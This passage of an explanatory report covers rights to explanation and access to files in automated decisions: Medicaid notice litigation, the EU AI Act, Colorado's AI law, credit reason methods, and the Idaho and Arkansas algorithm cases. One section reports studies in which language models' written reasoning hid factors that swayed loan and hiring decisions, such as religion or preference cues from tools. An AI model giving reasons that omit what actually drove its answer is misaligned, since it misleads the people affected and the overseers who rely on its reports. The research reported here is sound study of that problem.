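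The judge ordered Florida to stop ending this group's coverage because of income until it could send adequate letters. Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the state had 60 days to send new letters, with a new chance to appeal, to people who had lost coverage since 31 March 2023 and had not got it back. WLRN put the number of people at roughly 500,000.

In *Appellants' Time-Sensitive Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (Bardos, Moore and Lukis, 2026), Florida asked the appeals court to suspend the order, citing an outdated mainframe computer and the cost of changing it. The state also argued that it had no duty to include each person's data in the letter. Courts may weigh cost under *Mathews*, and a short letter could be fair if people could easily phone for the details. But Florida's call centre was understaffed and dropped calls, and the judge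 did not accept that it made up for the inadequate letters.

The appeals court refused to suspend the order. The National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* reports that Florida then had until 1 May to send corrected letters to people without coverage or restore their coverage. In July, Venkatasubban's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) reported that the state had made the change within months. On 4 November 2026 the appeals court upheld the ruling and left the order in place, so Florida must tell people the income figures it used before it ends their coverage.

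Florida's letters were easier to fix than Missouri's call centres because one computer system produced them all, so a single repair reached everyone the defect had affected. The litigation did not establish how many of the 500,000 had actually been ineligible. A clear letter also helps only people who read it and have time to respond. Florida's letters left out ordinary facts about a family, which are easier to supply than an explanation of how a budget formula works, the subject of an earlier Medicaid dispute in Idaho.

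### Europe's AI Act and Colorado's new law

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful. The person can then ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

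Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some people whom the GDPR misses. If an official reviewed someone's file, that person might not be able to show that a machine decided alone, but could still ask how the official had used the machine's output. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The version of the Act adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. Those rules are in a different chapter, but Article 86 depends on the same list of systems, so organisations have some basis for arguing that it should start when those rules do.

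Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* notes that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026. The governor signed a narrower law, SB 26-189, on 14 May. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the new law mainly requires transparency and gives consumers a few rights, although companies can still be liable under ordinary discrimination law.

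Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to provide further information, including a plain-language description of the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) adds that people can, in some circumstances, correct their data and get meaningful human review. Companies must also keep compliance records for at least three years, which an investigator could use to check the explanations.

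The Colorado law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the state attorney general will be able to enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A person who receives no explanation can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the Colorado law, whereas ECOA allows a refused borrower to sue the lender.

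## Are the reasons an automated system gives the real ones?

A refusal letter can give specific, readable reasons that had little to do with the refusal. A faithful explanation names what produced the output. If the system adds up points, anyone who has the points can check the reasons by arithmetic. For more complex models, lenders use a separate method to work out the reasons afterwards, whereas a language model writes the reasons itself.

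### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The main reason for a refusal is usually the factor that cost the applicant most points, but the lender has to decide what to measure the loss from. Suppose a refused applicant has these scores:

| Factor | Applicant's score | Maximum | Loss against maximum | Population average | Loss against average |
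|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Recent applications | 15 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 15 |

Card use is the main reason when the applicant's points are compared with the maximum, but when they are compared with the population average, it drops to last place and a short credit history becomes the main reason. Both calculations describe the scorecard correctly. Card use looks worse against the maximum because hardly anyone gets close to the full 80 points for it, and this applicant is only slightly below average.

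American law narrows the choice. The official commentary on Regulation B, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, names two methods, which compare an applicant's scores with the average for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. It does not name the maximum, but a lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either named method. Here the maximum does not match the population average, because a notice with two reasons would list card use and credit history under the maximum, but credit history and recent applications under the average. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) dates the staff interpretation that suggests the two methods to 1985.

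### Sharing out a model's score

When the effect of one factor depends on the others, a lender can use Shapley attribution, which divides the difference between two applicants' scores among the factors. The lender chooses a reference applicant, typically one it would approve, and turns that profile into the refused applicant's one factor at a time. It records how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order:

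share of a factor = average over all orders of (score after switching the factor − score before switching it)

Shapley decomposition divides the difference between two applicants' scores among the factors behind it, and the shares always add up to the full difference. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo demonstrated the method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their example model declined any card application with a predicted default probability above 25 percent. They compared a refused applicant at 29.4 percent with an approved one at 1.6 percent. The age of the applicant's credit accounted for about 59 percent of the difference in score, and recent credit inquiries for about 31 percent. For another refused applicant, at 85.8 percent, overdue accounts mattered most.

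An explanation method that switches factors one at a time and averages their effects over the possible orders can leave out the fact most useful to an applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Whichever of credit history and card use is switched second gets all 4, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names missed payments and inquiries, even though lowering card use alone would take 4 off the score.

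Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A lender could instead rank factors by how much the score changes when each is corrected alone, but this method fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would show no effect for either.

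The reasons also depend on which reference applicant the lender uses for comparison. Nair and colleagues used a very favourable profile in their example, although their method allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant close to the pass mark, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. A comparison with an ideal customer may point to weaknesses that many approved customers share. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) adds that shares can add up exactly even when the lender has chosen an inappropriate reference. If the lender grouped related data together, a large share for card debt also does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

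Researchers have tried to measure faithfulness directly, but their measures conflict. One test deletes the named factors and checks whether the model's support for its decision falls sharply. Another keeps only the named factors and checks whether that support remains. If an application contains two unpaid debts, either of which is enough for refusal, a notice that names only one passes the second test but fails the first. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" has no complete meaning until someone specifies the explanation's claim. For a refusal notice, that means deciding whether it should show how much each factor contributed to the score or direct the applicant to the errors and changes that matter most.

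### What would have changed the answer

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for an application that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the opposite result. The software only has to run the model repeatedly, so nobody needs to understand how the model works internally. The applicant gets an explanation that is easy to read, such as "We would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." Such a statement can be true of the model, but many others will be too, and the organisation decides which one the applicant sees.

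Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of Kenji, whom a model rejects for a job. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that reports only the first fact tells the truth but leaves out his grounds for a discrimination complaint. Checking race and sex separately may not be enough, because a model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted only if she were a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden characteristics.

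Wrong data can go unnoticed in the same way, unless the explanation happens to mention it. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her what ratio she needed, since hers is already lower. Their remedy is for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right, which is simpler than any explanation method.

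Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish between changing your circumstances to qualify next time and showing that the original decision was wrong. Suppose an explanation shows that a refused applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. If larger loans are in fact riskier, the model is wrong somewhere near her case. But most models are wrong somewhere, so this doesn't prove that her own refusal was a mistake.

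They prove versions of this result for counterfactuals and for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant, and Anchors looks for a few facts that are enough to keep the decision the same. They judge a Shapley-based method even less helpful here, because it relies heavily on predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

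According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence do better: evidence that the data is wrong, that the model left out a fact that would change the answer, or that equally good models give different answers for the same person. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 models, all about equally accurate, and 60 of them would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. The bank's choice among them may have depended on something as arbitrary as a random starting number.

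Huang and Grote ask what should be enough to trigger a review, and a counterfactual about race is enough, while Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and ask what should overturn a decision as inaccurate. A counterfactual can therefore be strong evidence that a decision was unlawful but weak evidence about whether the applicant would have repaid. Both groups of researchers also want people to be able to test the model with changed inputs, which goes beyond the duty to give reasons.

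### Language models that write their own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an official's working notes, but it may leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same case with and without some detail. If the answer changes, faithful reasoning should mention the detail.

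*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises the earlier results. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. In 2026 Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a monitor that could read the entire chain of thought.

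Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. They used a language model to suggest details that might matter, such as religion or writing style, and to produce pairs of applications that differed in one such detail. They counted a detail as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped.

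On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that flipped when the applicant's religion changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An applicant who read only one version would have seen a sensible discussion of debt. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that showed good English by 4.8 points and formally written ones by 4.4 points, mostly without citing either factor.

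These effects are fairly small, the loan applications were synthetic, and the models date from 2025. The models also openly discussed many other details that influenced their decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast did so unusually often, mentioning one race-related detail in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues found no hidden influences in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because its reasoning mentioned the applicants' backgrounds. The biases were still present, so a decision can be unfair even when the stated reasons are faithful.

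In a benefits office, a model would often find such details in documents retrieved from a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested how much the source matters. They gave 15 models a cue about someone's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or through a tool that returned emails, notes or a profile. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it.

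Every model recorded the cue less often when it came through the tool than when it came in the message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate also fell when the models had to infer the preference from raw documents instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

How many answers a cue influences silently depends on two rates:

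silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning records it in 60 percent of those, 20 percent of all answers follow the cue with no record of it in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked for views on matters such as refugee resettlement, so applying their result to case files is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is worrying because a case file contains many raw documents from which a model could infer things about a claimant.

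Other evidence is more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models, in some cases with cues they had to decode. When not told to conceal anything, the models tended to write out how they used the cue, even when they could have decoded it silently. The paper warns that this could change if developers train models against a monitor. The type of cue may explain part of the difference from the other results, since decoding a hint lends itself to written working, while a claimant's tone or religion can sway an answer without any.

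### Do human officials give their real reasons?

Judges' written reasons can also leave out factors that influenced their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real international case. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

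That was a small experiment, and a later one points the other way. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the outcome, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The reasons people give can thus leave out what mattered and cite law that made little difference. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found in experiments that Chinese judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision afterwards.

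Writing reasons may still improve a decision, depending on who writes them and when. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less biased than those who decided straight away. A compulsory pause for thought had a similar effect. When judges delegated the writing, as some do to law clerks, their biases grew stronger. Katz and Zamir (2025) studied a related effect in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. Katz reports on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* page that judges who give written reasons tend to follow legal rules more closely and rely less on their own sense of fairness.

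Liu's result on delegation is a warning for agencies that want language models to draft their decisions. An official who decides first and then has a model write the justification gets a more polished letter but skips the step that seems to reduce bias. Liu did not test language models, but this arrangement is close to the one that made judges' decisions worse.

Human officials also struggle to explain their decisions. A court repeatedly found the explanations given by the Board of Veterans' Appeals inadequate. Regulation B's commentary applies a similar standard to people and scorecards, so a loan officer's stated reasons must relate to factors the officer actually reviewed. Checking whether the officer complied is much harder than checking a model, because the officer would remember the file, while researchers can run a model on the same file a thousand times with one detail changed.

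### Could AI make agencies easier to check?

Legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Agencies need expertise for complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. For over a century, the law has therefore required agencies to keep records and give reasons, and these requirements have themselves become a burden. In Caputo's example, the federal government took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble to meet a legal requirement for a "concise general statement".

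Caputo expects AI to lower the cost of understanding such a record. A court or a citizens' group could use it to translate technical passages and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. Caputo proposes three changes to the law:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system that they use in a decision, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect changes the rule the system applies would require a new public procedure.
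- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise.

More speculatively, Caputo suggests that better methods for examining a model's internal workings might one day let overseers verify an agency's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human officials.

A good argument for the proposal is that one evaluation can cover thousands of decisions by the same system, whereas interviewing one caseworker reveals little about the next. The dossiers would have many uses of AI to cover, since American agencies reported more than 3,600 in their 2025 inventory. But a model that summarises the record for a court could leave out what mattered, just as a model that writes a decision can. Repeated testing of what the system does is the more dependable part of the proposal, because it does not rely on the system's own account. Even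 testing calls for caution, since the veterans' board's internal checks produced flattering accuracy figures for years.

### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a bad outcome. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin that asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

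On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

This supports the old argument that people accept a loss more readily after a fair process, at least when the loss is hypothetical. The effect on accuracy depends on who stops appealing. A good explanation should discourage appeals against correct decisions and encourage appeals against wrong ones by showing people the mistake. The release reports no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, so the average fall in appeals could include people who had good reason to appeal.

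Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 300 of whom would normally appeal. If a reassuring letter lowers that to 200, another 100 mistakes will stand, and the agency's appeal figures will look better. A letter that reveals the wrong income figure the agency used might instead raise the number to 500. A general description of how the AI works could easily reduce appeals, because it gives people nothing about their own case to check. Fluent reasons from a language model carry the same risk when they leave out the factor that decided the case. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the explanation and whether the decision is correct, then count who appeals.

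## Can a person see the file when the file includes software?

Someone who doubts the reasons for a decision needs to see the material behind them. A paper file contains forms, medical reports and an official's notes. When software calculates the decision, the file also includes a formula, its data and the instructions for scoring people, and a private company may own some of these. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit over Idaho's Medicaid program that began in 2012, has dealt with the formula, the data and the instructions in turn. The people affected won most of the rulings, but in early 2026 the state still had no replacement for the tool they had challenged.

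### A budget from a spreadsheet

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual Medicaid budget for help at home, so they don't have to live in an institution. In July 2011 the state changed its formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the drop, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) is an interview with Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, who describes sudden cuts of 20 or 30 percent. He says that when he asked how the state had calculated the figures, officials told him it was a trade secret.

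The secret formula was simple arithmetic. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how it worked. An assessor interviewed the person and ticked boxes to record details such as whether they needed supervision or total support with using the toilet. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman, K.C., started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought her total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

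The case began on 18 January 2012, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. On 3 February the judge heard both sides and blocked the cuts (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Temporary Restraining Order*, 2012). Eppink says the judge also ordered the state to disclose the formula within weeks of the filing. A later injunction restored the old budgets and barred new cuts until the state sent adequate notices and let people copy the documents it had used. An appeals court upheld that protection in 2015.

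A partial settlement then greatly expanded access to the file. The resulting *Declaratory judgment* covers the state's past, present and future budget methods, along with the software, spreadsheets, studies, data and training manuals behind them. Members of the public could inspect the methods too. The judgment left out a copyrighted assessment booklet, which the two sides asked the judge to deal with separately.

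### What the experts found

K.C. could tell from the formula how much her age had cost her, but not whether that amount made sense. To find out, the plaintiffs' experts had to examine the data the state had used to build the tool.

The state started with records for 3,512 people. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21 percent. The state argued that this sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. But a large sample can still be biased if the people left out differ from those who remain, and the state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented.

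State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little, which meant hundreds of inadequate budgets. The state had never checked the actual number. A program manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

For a time, people could ask for a human to reconsider the tool's figure, and 62 percent of the reconsidered budgets rose. The state then abolished this step. These increases suggest that the tool missed needs a person could see. The 62 percent is not the tool's error rate, because people presumably asked for reconsideration when their budget looked too low. It is also not the success rate for formal appeals, which the ruling does not give.

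In March 2016 the judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating due process. He ordered the state to produce plans for improving and testing it, and for defining the vague "health and safety" standard that governed requests for more money.

Eppink told Stanley that testing the formula cost about $50,000 and that each official he questioned about how it worked pointed to someone else. That is one side's account, but it fits the state's failure to test the tool. A right to inspect software is worth little to someone who must pay $50,000 to use it. The plaintiffs' lawyers could afford the testing because they represented everyone in the program, and the court later ordered the state to pay them just over $400,000 in fees.

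### The copyrighted booklet

Assessors used the booklet that the public-access judgment had left out to score people's ability to do tasks such as eating and dressing, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at particular questions but not copy them, and it kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. So a man whose assessor had wrongly recorded that he could dress himself couldn't show the hearing officer the page with the mistake.

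The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers. The judge weighed this harm under the *Mathews* test and found the risk of wrongful cuts more serious. He thought the state could prevent most or all of the harm by releasing only the pages needed for a challenge, usually the scoring pages and worksheets, under a protective order restricting what people did with them. European courts have similarly weighed a company's secret against the person's need for it in cases about credit scores.

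The final settlement made this routine. People could request their own completed booklet after signing a form that explained the copyright limits. Many would still need help using it. About 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a coordinator who worked with them testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice. The judge therefore required the state to find each person a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

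### The vendor leaves

The settlement, which the judge approved in January 2017, also required a new budget tool. In the meantime, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

The state chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. It rates 49 items from 0 to 4 for the type, frequency and daily amount of support a person needs. The state planned to send people every rating and the scoring key. The plaintiffs also wanted the state to provide the assessors' manual, which explains what to consider for each item, but only to people who had a budget cut, requested the manual and signed a copyright form.

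The association refused to let participants have the manual "under any circumstances", although it sold the manual on its public website. It ended its contract with the state's assessment company on 30 June 2023. That August, a magistrate judge denied the state's request to keep the manual from participants. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) called the assessment a "black box" without the manual, because people could not question an assessor about instructions they had never seen. The judge suggested disclosing the manual under conditions or, failing that, independent assessors who could read it, help with an appeal and testify. The ruling survived a further challenge in March 2024, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

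By then the state had lost the tool. It also missed a June 2022 deadline for introducing a replacement, and in March 2025 the court held it in contempt. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) called this a close decision. The judge blamed the state for postponing the launch without asking the court for more time when conditions on federal pandemic funding made the launch harder. He did not blame it for choosing the assessment, since a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed it and apparently nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual.

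In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who is helping the two sides choose another tool. The state was "back to square one" in January 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The delay also gave lawmakers an argument for cutting spending. News From The States reported on a 2026 bill to reduce payments to care providers by $21.8 million, partly because some lawmakers said earlier increases had been meant for the abandoned tool.

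Idaho had little leverage over the vendor. According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment, so the vendor could lose Idaho and keep most of its business. A state has more leverage before it builds a program around a product. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies, when buying a system, settle how people will be able to challenge it.

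### Houston, Wisconsin and Spain

Other courts have dealt with secret software differently. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores estimating how much they had improved their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores, but the software company SAS kept its method secret even from the district. The teachers argued that they needed the equations and code to check their scores. A federal judge in Texas let their procedural due process claim go to trial and rejected their other claims. In his view, the Constitution did not require SAS to disclose its method, but if the district could not let teachers check the scores, the remedy was to stop using them for dismissals. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

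The Houston judge's solution protects both the vendor's property and the teacher. Much the same result came about by accident in Idaho, when the court ordered access and the vendor withdrew.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program weighed its inputs. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and left the weights secret. It reasoned that Loomis could check his answers and his criminal record, and that the score had not determined the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits. Checking the answers could reveal a false conviction on his record, but not a fault like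 Idaho's, where the amounts attached to correct answers were unreliable.

The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, asked for the source code in 2018 because it believed the program was refusing eligible people. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. It held that intellectual property was not an absolute bar to disclosure, particularly for software the state owned, and that the security risks did not justify secrecy.

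Civio relied on the public's right to information and did not have to show that BOSCO had refused anyone in particular. This kind of access lets an organisation with programmers check the rules for everybody. It does not give a refused household its own file, which might show that the program had used the wrong income.

### What a useful file would hold

BOSCO applies fixed rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the law. A programmer may be able to tell much less from the code for a model that learns from data, which might only contain instructions for adjusting a set of numbers until the predictions fit past cases. Those numbers determine the result, and they depend on the training records, so a bank and a benefits agency could run identical code and get completely different models. People could read the numbers in Idaho's formula one by one, but a large neural network may have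 billions, and no single one explains a decision.

A useful file would therefore record what happened in the particular case. The table shows a hypothetical one for a tenant whose housing benefit an agency has suspended.

| Part of the file | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Monthly wages of $3,100, from the tax office | The wages belong to someone else |
| Model version | Version 4.2 | The agency had already withdrawn this version |
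| Output | Risk score of 0.83 | The same inputs produce 0.61 when run again |
| Threshold | Suspend payment above 0.80 | The published limit was 0.85 |
| Comparable cases | Anonymous results for 20 tenants with similar wages and rent | The agency kept paying most of them |
| Log | An official approved the suspension 40 seconds after opening the file | Nobody read the tenant's letter |

Landau and colleagues stress that an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. It therefore has to keep old versions of the model, including the learned numbers, along with records of the training data and tests. Language models make this harder because they can give different answers to the same question, and an outside supplier may retire the version the agency used. The agency's log would then need to include the exact instructions, documents and output.

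### Do people with evidence win?

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) surveyed 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions in employment, credit, benefits and other areas. Among the challenges that had ended, 101 of 109 succeeded when the challengers had some access to evidence about the system, compared with 1 of 11 when they had none. With access, the success rate was between 92 and 94 percent whether the organisation's explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

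These figures can't show how much access improves someone's chances. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, people drop claims when the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and describes the survey as diagnostic, not causal.

One researcher also did all the coding, and some of the choices are doubtful. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases can usually do that, so the access measure partly reflects the strength of the case. Loomis counts as having no access, although he saw his scores and could check his answers. The plaintiffs in six failed lawsuits against online platforms count as having full access, although courts dismissed the suits before the stage when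 plaintiffs normally obtain internal documents. Moving those six out of that category would widen the gap.

The survey's numbers are also not entirely consistent. It counts 11 finished cases without access in one place and 13 in another. The case list marks three cases as having no access, but the text describes them as failures despite access. Some entries, such as Amazon's decision to abandon an internal hiring tool, are not lawsuits. *K.W. v. Armstrong* is counted as a success with full access, which is fair for the 2016 ruling but does not reflect the missing replacement.

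### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes counterfactual interrogation, a way to get evidence without opening the software. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy, change parts of their application and see whether the result changed. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual explanation, this lets the applicant choose what to vary, so someone who suspects racial bias can change the detail that suggests their race.

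In one hypothetical example, a hiring program scores Maria, aged 58, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and changing her name raises it to 0.58. The change of year would give her grounds for appeal because it turns a rejection into a pass. The change of name might also count if it moved her far enough up the ranking. She would not win automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference. The employer would also have to test the version of the program that rejected her, and if it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour.

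One objection is that people would learn to cheat. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests. He also points out that American civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords without causing widespread gaming. Fifty tests are too few to map a complex model but more than enough to find one cut-off. If everything else stays the same, six tests can locate an income limit between $0 and $64,000 to within $1,000. Knowing the limit is fairly harmless when the agency takes income from tax records, but much less so when applicants report their own. For fraud detection, Stewart would let licensed representatives run the tests instead.

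Organisations could cheat too, by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties like those for rigging emissions tests.

Privacy gets less attention in the proposal. The test copy would not show other people's records, but repeated queries can sometimes reveal whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Comparable cases could also expose people, since in a small Idaho town a disability, an age and a living arrangement could identify someone even without a name. The Idaho settlement allowed the state to remove identifying details, though removing too many would make the comparison useless.

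Stewart compares the cost to that of disputes over American credit reports, which number about 8 million a year and cost $5 to $10 each. The total is $40 million to $80 million a year, spread across a large industry. This is only a rough guide, because testing a model might cost more than checking a debt. Many people would also need help deciding what to test. Stewart proposes standard tests that run automatically and publicly funded experts for harder cases, which would matter a great deal to people like those in Idaho's program.

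Even a cheap, accurate test copy of the software would not have revealed much of what went wrong in Idaho. K.C. could have changed her answers and seen how many dollars each one was worth, but she would not have learned that the state had built the formula from a fifth of its records, or that an assessor had misapplied the manual. Finding those problems required the data and the scoring instructions.

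## Does the public get a say in the rules written into a model?

Seeing their file helps people only after an agency has used a formula to cut their care. Notice and comment should give them a chance to object before the agency applies the formula to anyone. When Arkansas let software decide how much help disabled people received at home, its public notice didn't mention the change, and seven of them sued the state.

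### A new method behind a new name

ARChoices is an Arkansas Medicaid program that pays carers to help disabled and elderly people wash, dress, eat and take medicine at home. Chief Justice Kemp wrote in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) that state nurses had used their professional judgment to set attendant-care hours for about 17 years. In January 2016 the Department of Human Services kept the nurses' 286-question assessment but began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set the hours. The algorithm sorted people into 23 tiers, ranging from 6 to 81 hours of care a week. Nurses could not move someone they thought was in the wrong tier.

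Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with everything he does, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had remained in soiled clothing and gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals.

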